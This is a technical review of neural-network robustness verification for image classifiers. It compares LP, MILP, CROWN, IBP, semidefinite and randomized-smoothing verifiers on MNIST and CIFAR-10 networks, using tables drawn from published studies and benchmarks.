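| NOR-MLP-B | 0.02 | 35.11% | 26.41% | 10.16–13.48% | 10.06% | 2.05% | 35–40% |
| NOR-MLP-B | 0.03 | 75.85% | 65.70% | 20.43–48.67% | 20.37% | 2.05% | 18–37% |
| NOR-MLP-B | 0.05 | 99.39% | 97.95% | 53.37–94.04% | 53.37% | 2.05% | 3–27% |
| LPD-MLP-B | 0.1 | 18.32% | 17.24% | 14.45% | 13.39% | 4.09% | 28% |
| LPD-MLP-B | 0.2 | 41.67% | 37.50% | 36.33% | 33.85% | 15.72% | 78% |
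| LPD-MLP-B | 0.3 | 66.85% | 60.17% | 59.85% | 57.29% | 39.22% | 95% |
| LPD-MLP-B | 0.4 | 87.89% | 83.62% | 83.17% | 81.85% | 67.97% | 90% |

On the ADV and NOR networks, LP-ALL closes less than half of the gap in every row. For ADV-MLP-B at ε = 0.1, it lowers the upper bound on the robust error from 71.34% to 61.59%, while the true value is at most 34.37%. MILP therefore verifies at least 27% of the test images that no verifier subject to the barrier can. This lower bound doesn't depend on the strength of the attack or on what MILP would have found with more time.

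Whether the gain is small depends partly on how it is presented. Expressed as certified accuracy, the same row goes from 28.66% with LP-GREEDY to 38.41% with LP-ALL, so LP-ALL certifies about a third more images. Someone who needs certificates for this network might well want the extra ones, but LP-ALL's certified accuracy is still not close to the true robust accuracy.

### When the linear program is nearly exact

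LP-ALL gains much more in the LPD rows. At ε = 0.3, it lowers the bound on robust error from 66.85% to 60.17%, and the exact robust error is 59.85%. This removes 6.68 of the 7.00 percentage points of excess. The barrier still exists on this network, but it hardly matters because even a perfect verifier could lower the bound by only another 0.32 points. How much the LP loses depends on the network as well as on the relaxation, so LP-ALL's gain is not always small.

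Salman and colleagues acknowledge the large relative improvement at high ε but give it little weight because these networks have high error rates. That is fair for ε = 0.3, where the network misclassifies 39.22% of unaltered digits, too many for practical use.

The LPD network for ε = 0.1 is more usable, with a test error of 4.09%. Here LP-ALL closes only 1.08 points of LP-GREEDY's 3.87-point gap, but that gap was already fairly small. The adversarially trained network for the same ε has a slightly lower test error, 3.33%, but its true robust error is at least 16.25%, against 14.45% for the LPD network.

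The exact values also show that PGD underestimates the true robust error by between 1.1 and 2.6 percentage points on the four LPD networks. At ε = 0.3, PGD is 2.56 points below the exact value and LP-ALL is 0.32 points above it. The attack therefore accounts for nearly nine tenths of the gap between them, though without the exact value someone could easily have attributed the gap to the verifier.

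### How far each verifier can certify

For larger networks, the study compares each verifier's certified radius with the smallest ε at which PGD finds an adversarial example. It uses only ten random test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 because every step of LP-ALL's binary search repeats the whole layer-by-layer computation.

CNN-SMALL has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a layer of 100 units. CNN-WIDE-k has 4 × k and 8 × k filters. CNN-DEEP-k has k convolutional layers with 8 filters each and k with 16. MLP-[9]-500 has nine hidden layers of 500 neurons, and the other two MLPs are named the same way. The ADV and LPD networks were trained at ε = 0.1 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

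Each cell gives the mean radius in thousandths for LP-GREEDY / LP-ALL / PGD. The study reports no values for three of the LPD networks.

| Network | Normal | ADV | LPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | | | |
| CNN-SMALL | 15.0 / 18.9 / 52.7 | 73.4 / 85.9 / 155.2 | 153.2 / 160.8 / 226.7 |
| CNN-WIDE-1 | 14.1 / 16.9 / 39.6 | 81.5 / 91.8 / 142.9 | 116.7 / 122.6 / 183.7 |
| CNN-WIDE-2 | 13.3 / 16.8 / 44.0 | 91.5 / 104.0 / 179.9 | 148.1 / 169.8 / 221.7 |
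| CNN-WIDE-4 | 12.8 / 16.5 / 47.2 | 67.6 / 79.9 / 178.0 | 142.3 / 155.2 / 217.6 |
| CNN-WIDE-8 | 10.8 / 13.4 / 47.8 | 62.6 / 77.7 / 181.1 | – |
| CNN-DEEP-1 | 15.2 / 19.6 / 44.8 | 94.7 / 100.2 / 166.4 | 136.1 / 142.9 / 184.2 |
| CNN-DEEP-2 | 6.1 / 8.8 / 43.3 | 102.5 / 112.8 / 185.7 | – |
| MLP-[9]-500 | 12.6 / 16.8 / 45.8 | 20.8 / 28.5 / 129.5 | – |
| MLP-[9]-100 | 11.4 / 14.2 / 31.4 | 19.4 / 25.4 / 94.6 | 68.3 / 74.0 / 103.9 |
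| MLP-[2]-100 | 14.2 / 15.8 / 28.1 | 41.7 / 43.8 / 81.2 | 81.5 / 85.3 / 118.1 |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| CNN-SMALL | 7.5 / 8.5 / 20.1 | 24.3 / 27.6 / 37.9 | 67.3 / 77.8 / 157.0 |
| CNN-WIDE-1 | 7.0 / 7.6 / 14.6 | 58.5 / 67.8 / 115.5 | 57.0 / 65.8 / 122.0 |
| CNN-WIDE-2 | 8.3 / 9.5 / 22.2 | 42.1 / 49.1 / 74.1 | 73.2 / 87.4 / 157.0 |
| CNN-WIDE-4 | 4.1 / 4.6 / 11.0 | 29.1 / 35.5 / 71.6 | 41.6 / 48.5 / 104.5 |

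LP-ALL's mean radius is 5% to 43% larger than LP-GREEDY's on MNIST and 8% to 22% larger on CIFAR-10. This closes 5% to 29% of the gap between LP-GREEDY's radius and PGD's. Salman and colleagues put PGD's radius at 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius on normally and adversarially trained MNIST networks, less than 1.5 times on LPD networks, and 1.5 to 2 times on CIFAR-10. Dividing the means in the table gives a slightly wider range for CIFAR-10, from 1.4 to 2.4.

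The remaining gap tends to grow with network size. On adversarially trained MNIST networks, it rises from a factor of 1.6 for CNN-WIDE-1 to 2.3 for CNN-WIDE-8. For adversarially trained MLPs, it is 1.9 with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, 3.7 with nine such layers, and 4.5 with nine layers of 500. Untrained networks with random weights also have a gap, mostly a factor of 2 to 3, so training alone doesn't explain it.

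On CIFAR-10, LP-LAST, which solves only the final linear programs, achieves 39% to 81% of LP-ALL's improvement over LP-GREEDY with a tiny fraction of the work. On the nine-layer MLPs with normal or adversarial training, it achieves only 15% to 28%. Most of the improvement in those deep networks comes from tighter bounds on the hidden neurons, as one would expect if looseness in the early layers' bounds grows from layer to layer.

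These comparisons are less precise than they look in the tables, because the searches for LP-LAST and LP-ALL stopped at a tolerance of 5% of LP-GREEDY's radius to save time. On 12 of the 27 MNIST networks, LP-LAST's mean radius is exactly 5% above LP-GREEDY's, and the same is true of LP-ALL on four of them. Those figures probably reflect the search's step size more than a measured gain. On one untrained CIFAR-10 network, LP-LAST even has a smaller radius than LP-GREEDY (0.00852 against 0.00893), although it can never be looser when both use the same limits. The error is about 5%, so a 5% gain may not be real, though gains of 20% or 40% are reliable.

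Ten images is also a very small sample. The adversarially trained MLP-[2]-100 has the same architecture, training method and training ε as ADV-MLP-B at 0.1, which withstands PGD at ε = 0.1 on 84% of the test set. The mean PGD radius over that test set must therefore be at least 0.084, even if every other image had a radius of zero, but the ten-image mean is 0.081. Either the ten images were less robust than average, or the networks or attacks differed in a way the paper doesn't describe.

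### Does a small gain show that there is a barrier?

The study's argument combines two findings, that LP-ALL proves little more than LP-GREEDY and that LP-ALL is still far from exact. Only the second makes the ceiling a practical problem, because LP-ALL would also gain little if LP-GREEDY were already nearly exact. Even when LP-ALL does gain a lot, it can still be far from exact.

The radius search is weak evidence for the second finding because its only upper bound comes from PGD. A factor of 2 between LP-ALL and PGD could in principle be mostly due to PGD failing to find closer adversarial examples. The robust-error experiment doesn't have this problem, but it covers only small fully connected networks, and the time limit left some of its rows nearly uninformative. For NOR-MLP-B at ε = 0.05, MILP certifies only 4 percentage points more than LP-ALL, and the true robust error could be anywhere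 between 53.37% and 94.04%.

*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham et al., 2020) narrowed these ranges by running a semidefinite verifier on the same networks with 500 test images. For NOR-MLP-B at 0.05, it certified 28.0% of the images, and 46.6% withstood PGD. The robust error on those images is therefore between 53.4% and 72.0%, while LP-ALL's bound on the full test set is 97.95%. For ADV-MLP-B at 0.1, it certified 79.2%, and 84.0% withstood PGD, so the robust error is between 16.0% and 20.8%. If these figures carry over to the full test set, LP-ALL's bound of 61.59% is at least about 41 points too high and closes only 18% to 19% of the gap. In both cases, the loose MILP range had made LP-ALL look better than it was.

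In that comparison, Dathathri and colleagues list MILP's verified accuracy on ADV-MLP-B as 34.4%, a figure they take from earlier work. It should be 65.6%, because 34.37% is the MILP bound on the robust *error* in the 2019 table. With this correction, the semidefinite verifier still has the higher verified accuracy, but by about 14 points instead of 45. They converted the NOR-MLP-B entry, 6.0%, correctly.

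Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, came closest to repeating the experiment. They used the original weights of three MLP-B networks and wrote their own version of LP-ALL, which they checked against the original code. Their main test limits the Euclidean (ℓ2) length of the whole perturbation, instead of the change to each pixel. It also includes CROWN, the fast verifier missing from the 2019 tables. The counts are out of the first 1,000 correctly classified images:

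| Network | ℓ2 radius | CROWN certifies | LP-ALL certifies | Withstand PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-MLP-B | 1.0 | 45 | 209 | 774 |
| ADV-MLP-B | 1.3 | 7 | 25 | 614 |
| ADV-MLP-B | 1.5 | 1 | 11 | 471 |
| LPD-MLP-B | 1.0 | 120 | 411 | 755 |
| LPD-MLP-B | 1.3 | 16 | 61 | 612 |
| LPD-MLP-B | 1.5 | 5 | 23 | 505 |
| NOR-MLP-B | 0.3 | 420 | 728 | 916 |
| NOR-MLP-B | 0.5 | 46 | 232 | 732 |
| NOR-MLP-B | 0.7 | 0 | 37 | 485 |

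At the smallest radius for each network, LP-ALL certifies between 1.7 and 4.6 times as many images as CROWN. At the largest radii, both verifiers certify almost none. Even where LP-ALL gains most, it fails to certify many robust images. On ADV-MLP-B at radius 1.0, Chiu and Zhang's own verifier certifies 762 images, so at least 553 of the images LP-ALL fails to certify are robust, not cases where PGD missed an adversarial example.

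The LPD network loses its advantage in this test. At radius 1.0, LP-ALL certifies 411 images and their verifier certifies 730. The network was trained to resist per-pixel changes of up to 0.1. LP bounds were nearly exact in the 2019 study, but this evidently doesn't hold for every other kind of perturbation.

In the same experiment, run on a laptop, LP-ALL took 8 to 20 seconds per image and CROWN took 7 to 13 milliseconds, so LP-ALL was roughly 700 to 2,300 times slower. The networks had only 200 hidden neurons.

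Linear programs still do badly in recent work. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports that, on a network with one hidden layer at ε = 0.1, an LP verifier certifies 12.31% of inputs and a semidefinite verifier certifies 86.15%. This experiment does not repeat the 2019 study, but with only one hidden layer, the bounds on the hidden neurons' inputs are exact without solving any LP. If the verifier uses the full triangle relaxation, it therefore already matches LP-ALL on this network, and loose bounds can't explain the gap. The sample was probably small, since the reported percentages are all multiples of 1/65.

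The evidence for a practical barrier is therefore stronger now than it was in 2019, at least for small networks that were not trained to be verifiable. The barrier applies only to the kind of relaxation the theorems cover. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes it with a tighter relaxation that still handles one neuron at a time but accounts for all of that neuron's inputs.

Salman and colleagues also note that the barrier may not be a problem when the goal is to train a certifiable network, because training may produce a network on which the relaxation is accurate. They cite interval bounds, which are usually loose but gave then state-of-the-art certified accuracy when used carefully in training. They still expect tighter bounds to help. Dathathri and colleagues test a network that an earlier team trained to be certifiable, using an LP-based bound. At ε = 0.1, a plain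 LP certifies 79.4% of the images and their semidefinite verifier certifies 80.2%, while 81.2% withstand PGD.

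## What happened when many verifiers were run on the same networks?

Salman and colleagues measured a single family of verifiers, but Li and colleagues compared 17 deterministic verifiers from several families on the same networks and images, with a limit of one minute per image. Their paper's table of deterministic results covers only CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The project's benchmark page, *Deterministic Verification Approaches (for DNNs)*, adds five more combinations of dataset and radius, along with running times and average certified radii.

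### Networks, verifiers and the time limit

The benchmark uses three fully connected (FCNN) and four convolutional (CNN) architectures. The last two columns give test accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images after two kinds of robust training at 8/255.

| Network | Layers | Neurons, MNIST | Neurons, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, PGD-trained | Accuracy, CROWN-IBP-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNNa | 3 fully connected | 50 | 50 | 34.13% | 30.59% |
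| FCNNb | 4 fully connected | 310 | 310 | 37.68% | 32.05% |
| FCNNc | 8 fully connected | 7,178 | 7,178 | 25.21% | 30.30% |
| CNNa | 2 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 4,814 | 6,254 | 49.42% | 40.51% |
| CNNb | 4 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 24,042 | 31,242 | 55.15% | 40.05% |
| CNNc | 4 convolutional, 3 fully connected | 48,074 | 62,474 | 54.01% | 40.11% |
| CNNd | 5 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 176,138 | 229,898 | 72.25% | 40.61% |

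Each architecture has five versions per dataset, for a total of 70 networks. One version is trained normally, two are trained adversarially with PGD, and two are trained with CROWN-IBP, which minimises a loss based on certified bounds. CROWN-IBP computes bounds on the hidden neurons with interval arithmetic and uses CROWN's back-substitution only for the final margin. The same calculation can certify a trained network, so CROWN-IBP is also one of the 17 verifiers.

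Li and colleagues tested the normally trained networks at small radii of 0.02 on MNIST and 0.5/255 on CIFAR-10. They tested the other networks at their training radius, which was 0.1 or 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 or 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Family | Verifiers |
|---|---|
| Complete | Bounded MILP, AI2 (branch and bound) |
| Layer-wise LP | LP-Full |
| Interval bounds | IBP |
| Zonotope bounds, linear bound propagation and their dual forms | Fast-Lin, WK (Wong and Kolter), CROWN, DeepPoly, CNN-Cert, CROWN-IBP, RefineZono |
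| Multi-neuron relaxation | K-ReLU |
| Semidefinite relaxation | SDPVerify, LMIVerify |
| Lipschitz bounds | Op-norm, FastLip, RecurJac |

Li and colleagues ran every verifier on the same 100 random test images from each dataset. They chose the 60-second limit so that one verifier could get through 14 networks in about a day, but they still put the total computing time at around two and a half months. The MNIST runs used a 24-core Xeon E5-2650 and a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, and the CIFAR-10 runs used a 24-core Xeon Platinum 8259CL and a Tesla T4.

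With 100 images, each image counts for one percentage point. Since all the verifiers were run on the same images, a gap of 20 points between two is solid evidence of a real difference, but a gap of one or two points could easily disappear on another sample.

### Results at three sizes

The next table gives certified accuracy and mean running time on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a small, a medium and a large network. "PGD" and "C-IBP" in the column headings are training methods. The mean time covers only correctly classified images, and 0.00 s means less than 0.005 s.

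| Verifier | FCNNa, PGD | FCNNa, C-IBP | CNNa, PGD | CNNa, C-IBP | CNNd, PGD | CNNd, C-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded MILP | 19%, 3.34 s | 27%, 0.95 s | 0%, 60 s | 34%, 4.55 s | 0%, 60 s | 0%, 60 s |
| AI2 | 19%, 3.68 s | 27%, 1.72 s | 8%, 49.39 s | 34%, 4.29 s | 0%, 60 s | 0%, 60 s |
| K-ReLU | 15%, 10.14 s | 27%, 7.66 s | 0%, 60 s | 32%, 32.65 s | 0%, 60 s | 0%, 60 s |
| LP-Full | 15%, 1.02 s | 27%, 0.82 s | 0%, 60 s | 0%, 60 s | 0%, 60 s | 0%, 60 s |
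| CROWN | 15%, 0.00 s | 27%, 0.00 s | 8%, 0.03 s | 33%, 0.03 s | 0%, 60 s | 0%, 60 s |
| DeepPoly | 15%, 0.05 s | 27%, 0.04 s | 8%, 1.95 s | 33%, 0.97 s | 0%, 60 s | 0%, 60 s |
| Fast-Lin | 15%, 0.01 s | 25%, 0.01 s | 3%, 1.49 s | 26%, 1.24 s | 0%, 60 s | 0%, 60 s |
| WK | 15%, 0.01 s | 25%, 0.00 s | 3%, 0.02 s | 26%, 0.01 s | 0%, 60 s | 5%, 5.71 s |
| CROWN-IBP | 9%, 0.00 s | 27%, 0.00 s | 0%, 0.01 s | 34%, 0.01 s | 0%, 0.01 s | 25%, 0.01 s |
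| IBP | 0%, 0.00 s | 27%, 0.00 s | 0%, 0.00 s | 34%, 0.01 s | 0%, 0.01 s | 28%, 0.01 s |
| SDPVerify | 0%, 60 s | 0%, 60 s | 0%, 60 s | 0%, 60 s | 0%, 60 s | 0%, 60 s |
| Accuracy under PGD | 22% | 28% | 34% | 34% | 41% | 31% |

On the PGD-trained FCNNa, the precision–runtime frontier consists of CROWN and Bounded MILP. CROWN certifies 15% almost instantly, and Bounded MILP certifies another 4% in about three seconds per image. On the PGD-trained CNNa, WK and CROWN are on the frontier. AI2 certifies the same 8% as CROWN but takes more than a thousand times as long. On the PGD-trained CNNd, no verifier certifies any images.

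On the networks trained with CROWN-IBP, verifiers that need little compute give the best results. IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN tie for best on FCNNa, IBP and CROWN-IBP tie on CNNa, and IBP alone leads on CNNd.

LP-Full and K-ReLU are not on the frontier for any of the 70 networks. Whenever either one certifies anything, some other verifier certifies at least as much in less time. A verifier's place on the frontier depends on its implementation as well as its method, so this doesn't mean their relaxations are useless. CROWN and DeepPoly should give the same bounds, for example, but on the PGD-trained CNNb at 8/255, CROWN takes 0.33 seconds per image and DeepPoly takes 38.23. On the same network, WK takes 0.09 seconds and Fast-Lin, its equivalent, takes 11.77. Li and colleagues mostly used the original developers' code, and the faster programs probably made better use of the GPU.

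### A linear program that proves less than CROWN

One MNIST result seems to contradict the convex relaxation barrier. On the PGD-trained FCNNa at ε = 0.1, LP-Full certifies 8% of the images and CROWN certifies 47%. Timeouts can't explain the gap, because LP-Full averaged 0.43 seconds over 92 correctly classified images, and a single timeout would have raised that average by 0.65 seconds.

The two programs were probably not solving the same problem. Fast-Lin, CNN-Cert and WK, like LP-Full, certify at most 8% on this network, while DeepPoly, RefineZono and K-ReLU certify between 47% and 51%. The two groups come from different code bases. The gap almost disappears on CIFAR-10, where LP-Full, Fast-Lin, CNN-Cert, WK, CROWN and DeepPoly all certify 15% on the PGD-trained FCNNa at 8/255.

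A likely explanation is that the programs treat black pixels differently. A pixel with value 0 can't become darker, so a program that clips inputs to the valid range from 0 to 1 has to cover only half the interval for that pixel. Most of an MNIST image is black, but few CIFAR-10 pixels are at either end of the range. A program that doesn't clip is still sound, but it has to prove robustness over a larger box. Looser bounds on the hidden neurons may also have weakened LP-Full, but they wouldn't explain why the gap depends so strongly on the dataset. When programs come from different code bases, the MNIST figures are therefore poor evidence about which relaxation is tighter.

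### Complete methods on small networks

Li and colleagues conclude that, among deterministic verifiers, complete methods are the best choice for relatively small networks. The benchmark page lists FCNNa and FCNNb as examples.

On all ten versions of FCNNa, a complete method certifies at least as many images as any other verifier. The largest advantage is on MNIST at ε = 0.1 after PGD training, where both complete methods certify 70% of images and the best incomplete one, K-ReLU, certifies 51%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, though, CROWN certifies 35%, the same as the complete methods, and is at least 200 times faster than either.

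The conclusion fails even on one version of FCNNb, a network with 310 neurons. When this network is trained with PGD on MNIST at ε = 0.1, Bounded MILP runs out of time on every image, AI2 certifies 1% of the images, and CROWN certifies 4% in about 0.01 seconds per image. None of these results is useful, since 80% of the images withstand PGD.

Yet Bounded MILP succeeds on a network a hundred times larger, the CROWN-IBP-trained CNNb for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which has 31,242 neurons. It certifies 36% in 27.30 seconds on average. That percentage is the highest of any verifier on this network, one point above IBP. For MILP, a small network with many unstable neurons can be harder than a large one with few, so "relatively small" is only a rough guide to whether a complete method will finish.

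### Larger networks and the PGD bound

According to the second conclusion, linear relaxations usually do best on larger networks, but their certified accuracy remains far below the PGD bound. The next table gives the highest certified accuracy any verifier reached on the networks without certified training, followed by the accuracy under PGD.

| Network | MNIST 0.02, normal | MNIST 0.1, PGD-trained | MNIST 0.3, PGD-trained | CIFAR-10 0.5/255, normal | CIFAR-10 2/255, PGD-trained | CIFAR-10 8/255, PGD-trained |
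|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNNa | 80 / 80 | 70 / 71 | 6 / 19 | 40 / 40 | 35 / 36 | 19 / 22 |
| FCNNb | 86 / 86 | 4 / 80 | 0 / 26 | 43 / 43 | 39 / 41 | 7 / 23 |
| FCNNc | 0 / 85 | 0 / 82 | 0 / 26 | 51 / 53 | 1 / 26 | 0 / 19 |
| CNNa | 89 / 92 | 32 / 94 | 0 / 81 | 51 / 51 | 34 / 43 | 8 / 34 |
| CNNb | 90 / 95 | 2 / 95 | 0 / 91 | 52 / 61 | 19 / 52 | 1 / 33 |
| CNNc | 5 / 93 | 0 / 95 | 0 / 90 | 45 / 49 | 13 / 49 | 0 / 36 |
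| CNNd | 0 / 97 | 0 / 97 | 0 / 92 | 3 / 76 | 0 / 62 | 0 / 41 |

Wherever a verifier certifies anything on CNNb, CNNc or CNNd, a linear relaxation reaches the top figure, sometimes in a tie with AI2. The gap to PGD depends heavily on the radius. At the smallest radii it is often modest, such as 90% against 95% on CNNb for MNIST. At the largest radii, linear relaxations still lead, but the best figure on these three networks is only 1%.

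Some of the gap may come from PGD instead of the verifiers. On the FCNNa trained with PGD for MNIST at ε = 0.3, both complete methods certify 6%. Bounded MILP averaged 0.63 seconds over 75 images, which is too short for any of them to have timed out. If the solver worked correctly, the true robust accuracy on this sample is therefore 6%, although 19% of the images withstand PGD. No exact robust accuracy is available for the larger networks.

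A verifier can also produce useful bounds when its certified accuracy is 0%. On the PGD-trained CNNa for MNIST at ε = 0.3, CROWN certifies no inputs, but its average certified radius is 0.174. The smallest perturbation that PGD finds averages 0.308. CROWN can thus prove this network fairly robust, though not at the radius in the table.

The average certified radii are misleading for slow verifiers. The binary search covers radii from 0 to 0.5, so it tests 0.25 first, and each image gets 120 seconds in total. A slow verifier can use all of that time on the first test, which is very hard, and finish with a radius of zero. On the normally trained FCNNb for MNIST, Bounded MILP certifies 84% of the images at ε = 0.02, yet its average certified radius is 0.000. A search that started from a small radius would have given a very different figure.

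### Networks trained for certification

The third conclusion is that IBP and CROWN can certify many inputs on CROWN-IBP-trained networks while other verifiers fail. Each cell in the table below gives the certified accuracy of these networks in percent, first on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and then on MNIST at 0.3.

| Verifier | CNNa | CNNb | CNNc | CNNd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 34 / 88 | 35 / 85 | 38 / 87 | 28 / 89 |
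| CROWN-IBP | 34 / 76 | 31 / 71 | 32 / 75 | 25 / 65 |
| CROWN | 33 / 40 | 20 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| WK | 26 / 6 | 15 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
| Bounded MILP | 34 / 88 | 36 / 84 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Accuracy under PGD | 34 / 90 | 39 / 94 | 40 / 93 | 31 / 94 |

The conclusion is right about IBP, which never falls more than nine points below the PGD figure on these eight networks, but wrong about plain CROWN. On CNNb for MNIST, IBP certifies 85% and CROWN only 7%, even though CROWN takes just 0.13 seconds per image and doesn't run out of time. Lyu and colleagues traced this weakness to CROWN's choice of lower lines. CROWN-IBP, the verifier used in the training loss, is the one that does well alongside IBP.

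CROWN's zeros on CNNc and CNNd probably have another cause. It seems more likely that CROWN ran out of GPU memory than that it needed a little more time, because its mean time on CIFAR-10 jumps from 0.46 seconds on CNNb to the full 60 seconds on CNNc, which has only twice as many neurons.

Bounded MILP also succeeds, matching IBP on CNNa and coming within a percentage point of it on CNNb. At a smaller radius, the choice of verifier makes little difference on CNNa. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, IBP certifies 95%, CROWN 93% and Fast-Lin 90%.

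CROWN-IBP training greatly reduces test accuracy on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8/255, the convolutional networks trained this way all have a test accuracy of about 40%, even though CNNd has 37 times as many neurons as CNNa. With PGD training, accuracy rises from 49.42% on CNNa to 72.25% on CNNd. The PGD-trained CNNd also withstands the attack on 41% of the benchmark images, compared with 31% for the CROWN-IBP-trained version. It may well be the more robust network, but none of the 17 verifiers can prove it robust on any image, while IBP certifies the CROWN-IBP-trained version on 28% of them. On MNIST, the loss of accuracy is small. At ε = 0.3, CNNd has a test accuracy of 99.38% with PGD training and 98.58% with CROWN-IBP training.

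### Semidefinite programs

Li and colleagues conclude that semidefinite methods usually take too long. In this benchmark, the semidefinite methods SDPVerify and LMIVerify reach the time limit on all 70 networks, including the ones with 50 neurons.

SDPVerify solves a larger problem than the number of neurons suggests, because its matrix has a row and a column for every input coordinate as well as every hidden neuron, plus one of each for the constant. FCNNa has only 40 hidden neurons, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so the matrix has 3,113 rows and almost five million distinct entries.

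Li and colleagues reimplemented both programs themselves, and a specialised solver, such as the one Dathathri and colleagues used, might do better. But Li and colleagues estimate that even this solver takes several hours to a day on a network with about a thousand neurons, so a somewhat longer time limit would not have changed the result.

### Why probabilistic certificates have their own ranking

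The 17 verifiers all bound the network as it stands. Randomized smoothing certifies a different function. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and answers with the most common class. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability p above one half, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this radius is about 0.64.

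The exact value of p is unknown, so the verifier estimates a lower bound for it by sampling. Li and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies of each image to pick the class and another 100,000 to certify it, with a failure probability of 0.001 per image. The expected number of false certificates over their 500 test images is therefore at most 0.5. A deterministic certificate can be false only because of rounding errors or bugs.

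The two kinds of certificate should also be ranked separately because they apply to different models. Suppose a smoothed network has a certified accuracy of 25.4% at 8/255, the best result for per-pixel changes in the paper's smoothing table, and IBP certifies 38% on CNNc. The difference could come from the noise, the architecture, the training or the test images, so it doesn't show that one verifier is tighter than the other.

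Probabilistic verifiers can be compared if they are run on the same smoothed network. On one smoothed residual network for CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, a certificate based on differential privacy covers 34.2% of the images, one based on f-divergences 62.2%, and the Neyman–Pearson certificate, which uses the formula above, 68.8%.

Smoothing suits ℓ2 changes better than per-pixel (ℓ∞) ones. Dividing an ℓ2 radius by the square root of the number of input coordinates gives an ℓ∞ radius. The radius of 0.64 becomes about 2.9/255 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 0.4/255 for a 224 × 224 pixel photograph from the much larger ImageNet collection. Even so, smoothing was the only approach in the survey that certified anything on ImageNet.

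### What the leaderboard ranks

Besides the benchmark, Li and colleagues compiled a leaderboard of the highest certified accuracies in peer-reviewed papers up to 1 August 2022. These are the five best entries for CIFAR-10 under per-pixel changes, with the type of verifier behind each:

| Place | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.2%, smoothing | 40.06%, smooth layers |
| 2 | 63.8%, smoothing | 35.42%, smooth layers |
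| 3 | 60.5%, polyhedra | 34.97%, interval |
| 4 | 54.12%, smooth layers | 33.38%, polyhedra |
| 5 | 53.97%, polyhedra | 33.06%, polyhedra |

"Smooth layers" are designed so that the scores change only slowly as the input moves, which makes a simple Lipschitz bound useful. The entries at 2/255 include probabilistic certificates, which the paper marks with an asterisk, so this list mixes probabilistic and deterministic certificates, while the benchmark keeps them separate.

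The leaderboard shows how much robustness anyone had proved on a dataset by any method, but not which verifier is tightest, because each result also depends on how the developers trained the network. For example, interval bounds rank above polyhedra at 8/255, although they are usually much looser on the same network. Two entries at 2/255 differ by 6.5 points even though both use polyhedra.

The benchmark's highest certified accuracies are 51% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 89% on MNIST at 0.3, both from IBP. The best deterministic entries on the leaderboard are higher, at 60.5% and 93.20%. Most of the difference must come from better training or different architectures, because the benchmark's IBP figures are already within three and five points of its PGD bounds on those networks.

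Such a list is unreliable even as a ranking of training methods. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) point out in *CTBench* that papers on certified training often use different schedules, different verifiers and poorly tuned settings. They built a benchmark that evaluates all the methods under the same conditions.

### The age of the results

The benchmark's figures cover verifiers from around 2017 to 2020. The 2023 paper describes α-β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound verifier that won the annual verification competition in 2021 and 2022, but omits it from the deterministic table. According to the paper, complete methods could by then handle up to about 10,000 neurons and roughly six layers without special training, and around 100,000 neurons with it. Judging complete verification by Bounded MILP's failure on 310 neurons would therefore badly underestimate what was already possible when the paper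 appeared.

The online leaderboard kept growing after the paper's cut-off and includes conference entries up to 2024. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best deterministic result rose from 60.5% to 63.78%. At 8/255, the best peer-reviewed result rose only from 40.06% to 40.39%.

Secure Learning Lab's *VeriGauge* toolbox collects the verifiers in one package, but it depends on the old software each of them needs. *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis* (2024) describes an attempt to repeat the published results with the toolbox. Some dependencies were outdated or no longer available, and others conflicted with one another or with the graphics drivers. Only some of the experiments ran, their results differed slightly from the published ones, and the study could not confirm the key findings on robust accuracy.

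## What proves more than the layer-wise linear program, and at what cost?

Multi-neuron and semidefinite relaxations are among the few methods that can, in theory, prove more than the layer-wise LP. But in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, the multi-neuron method K-ReLU never reached the precision–runtime frontier, and both semidefinite methods timed out on all 70 networks. Newer verifiers use the same ideas much more effectively, and some need only seconds per image.

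The two-neuron network from the first section shows how much each idea can tighten the LP bound. Its neurons are y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with inputs between −1 and 1. The true maximum of y₁ + y₂ is 2, and the LP gives an upper bound of 3.

| Method | Upper bound on y₁ + y₂ | What the relaxation uses |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise LP | 3 | The triangle of each ReLU |
| Optimised slopes (α-CROWN) | 3 | One lower and one upper line per ReLU, with the best lower slopes |
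| Semidefinite relaxation | 2.41 | Products of neuron values |
| Tightened single-neuron relaxation | 2 | Both inputs of each ReLU |
| Two-neuron relaxation | 2 | The joint region of both ReLUs |

### Optimised slopes

CROWN chooses the slope of each unstable neuron's lower line by a fixed rule. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead treats the slopes as variables, in a method now known as α-CROWN. The final bound is a closed-form function of the slopes, so a program can compute its gradient and adjust all the slopes to raise the bound. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the program can stop after any step.

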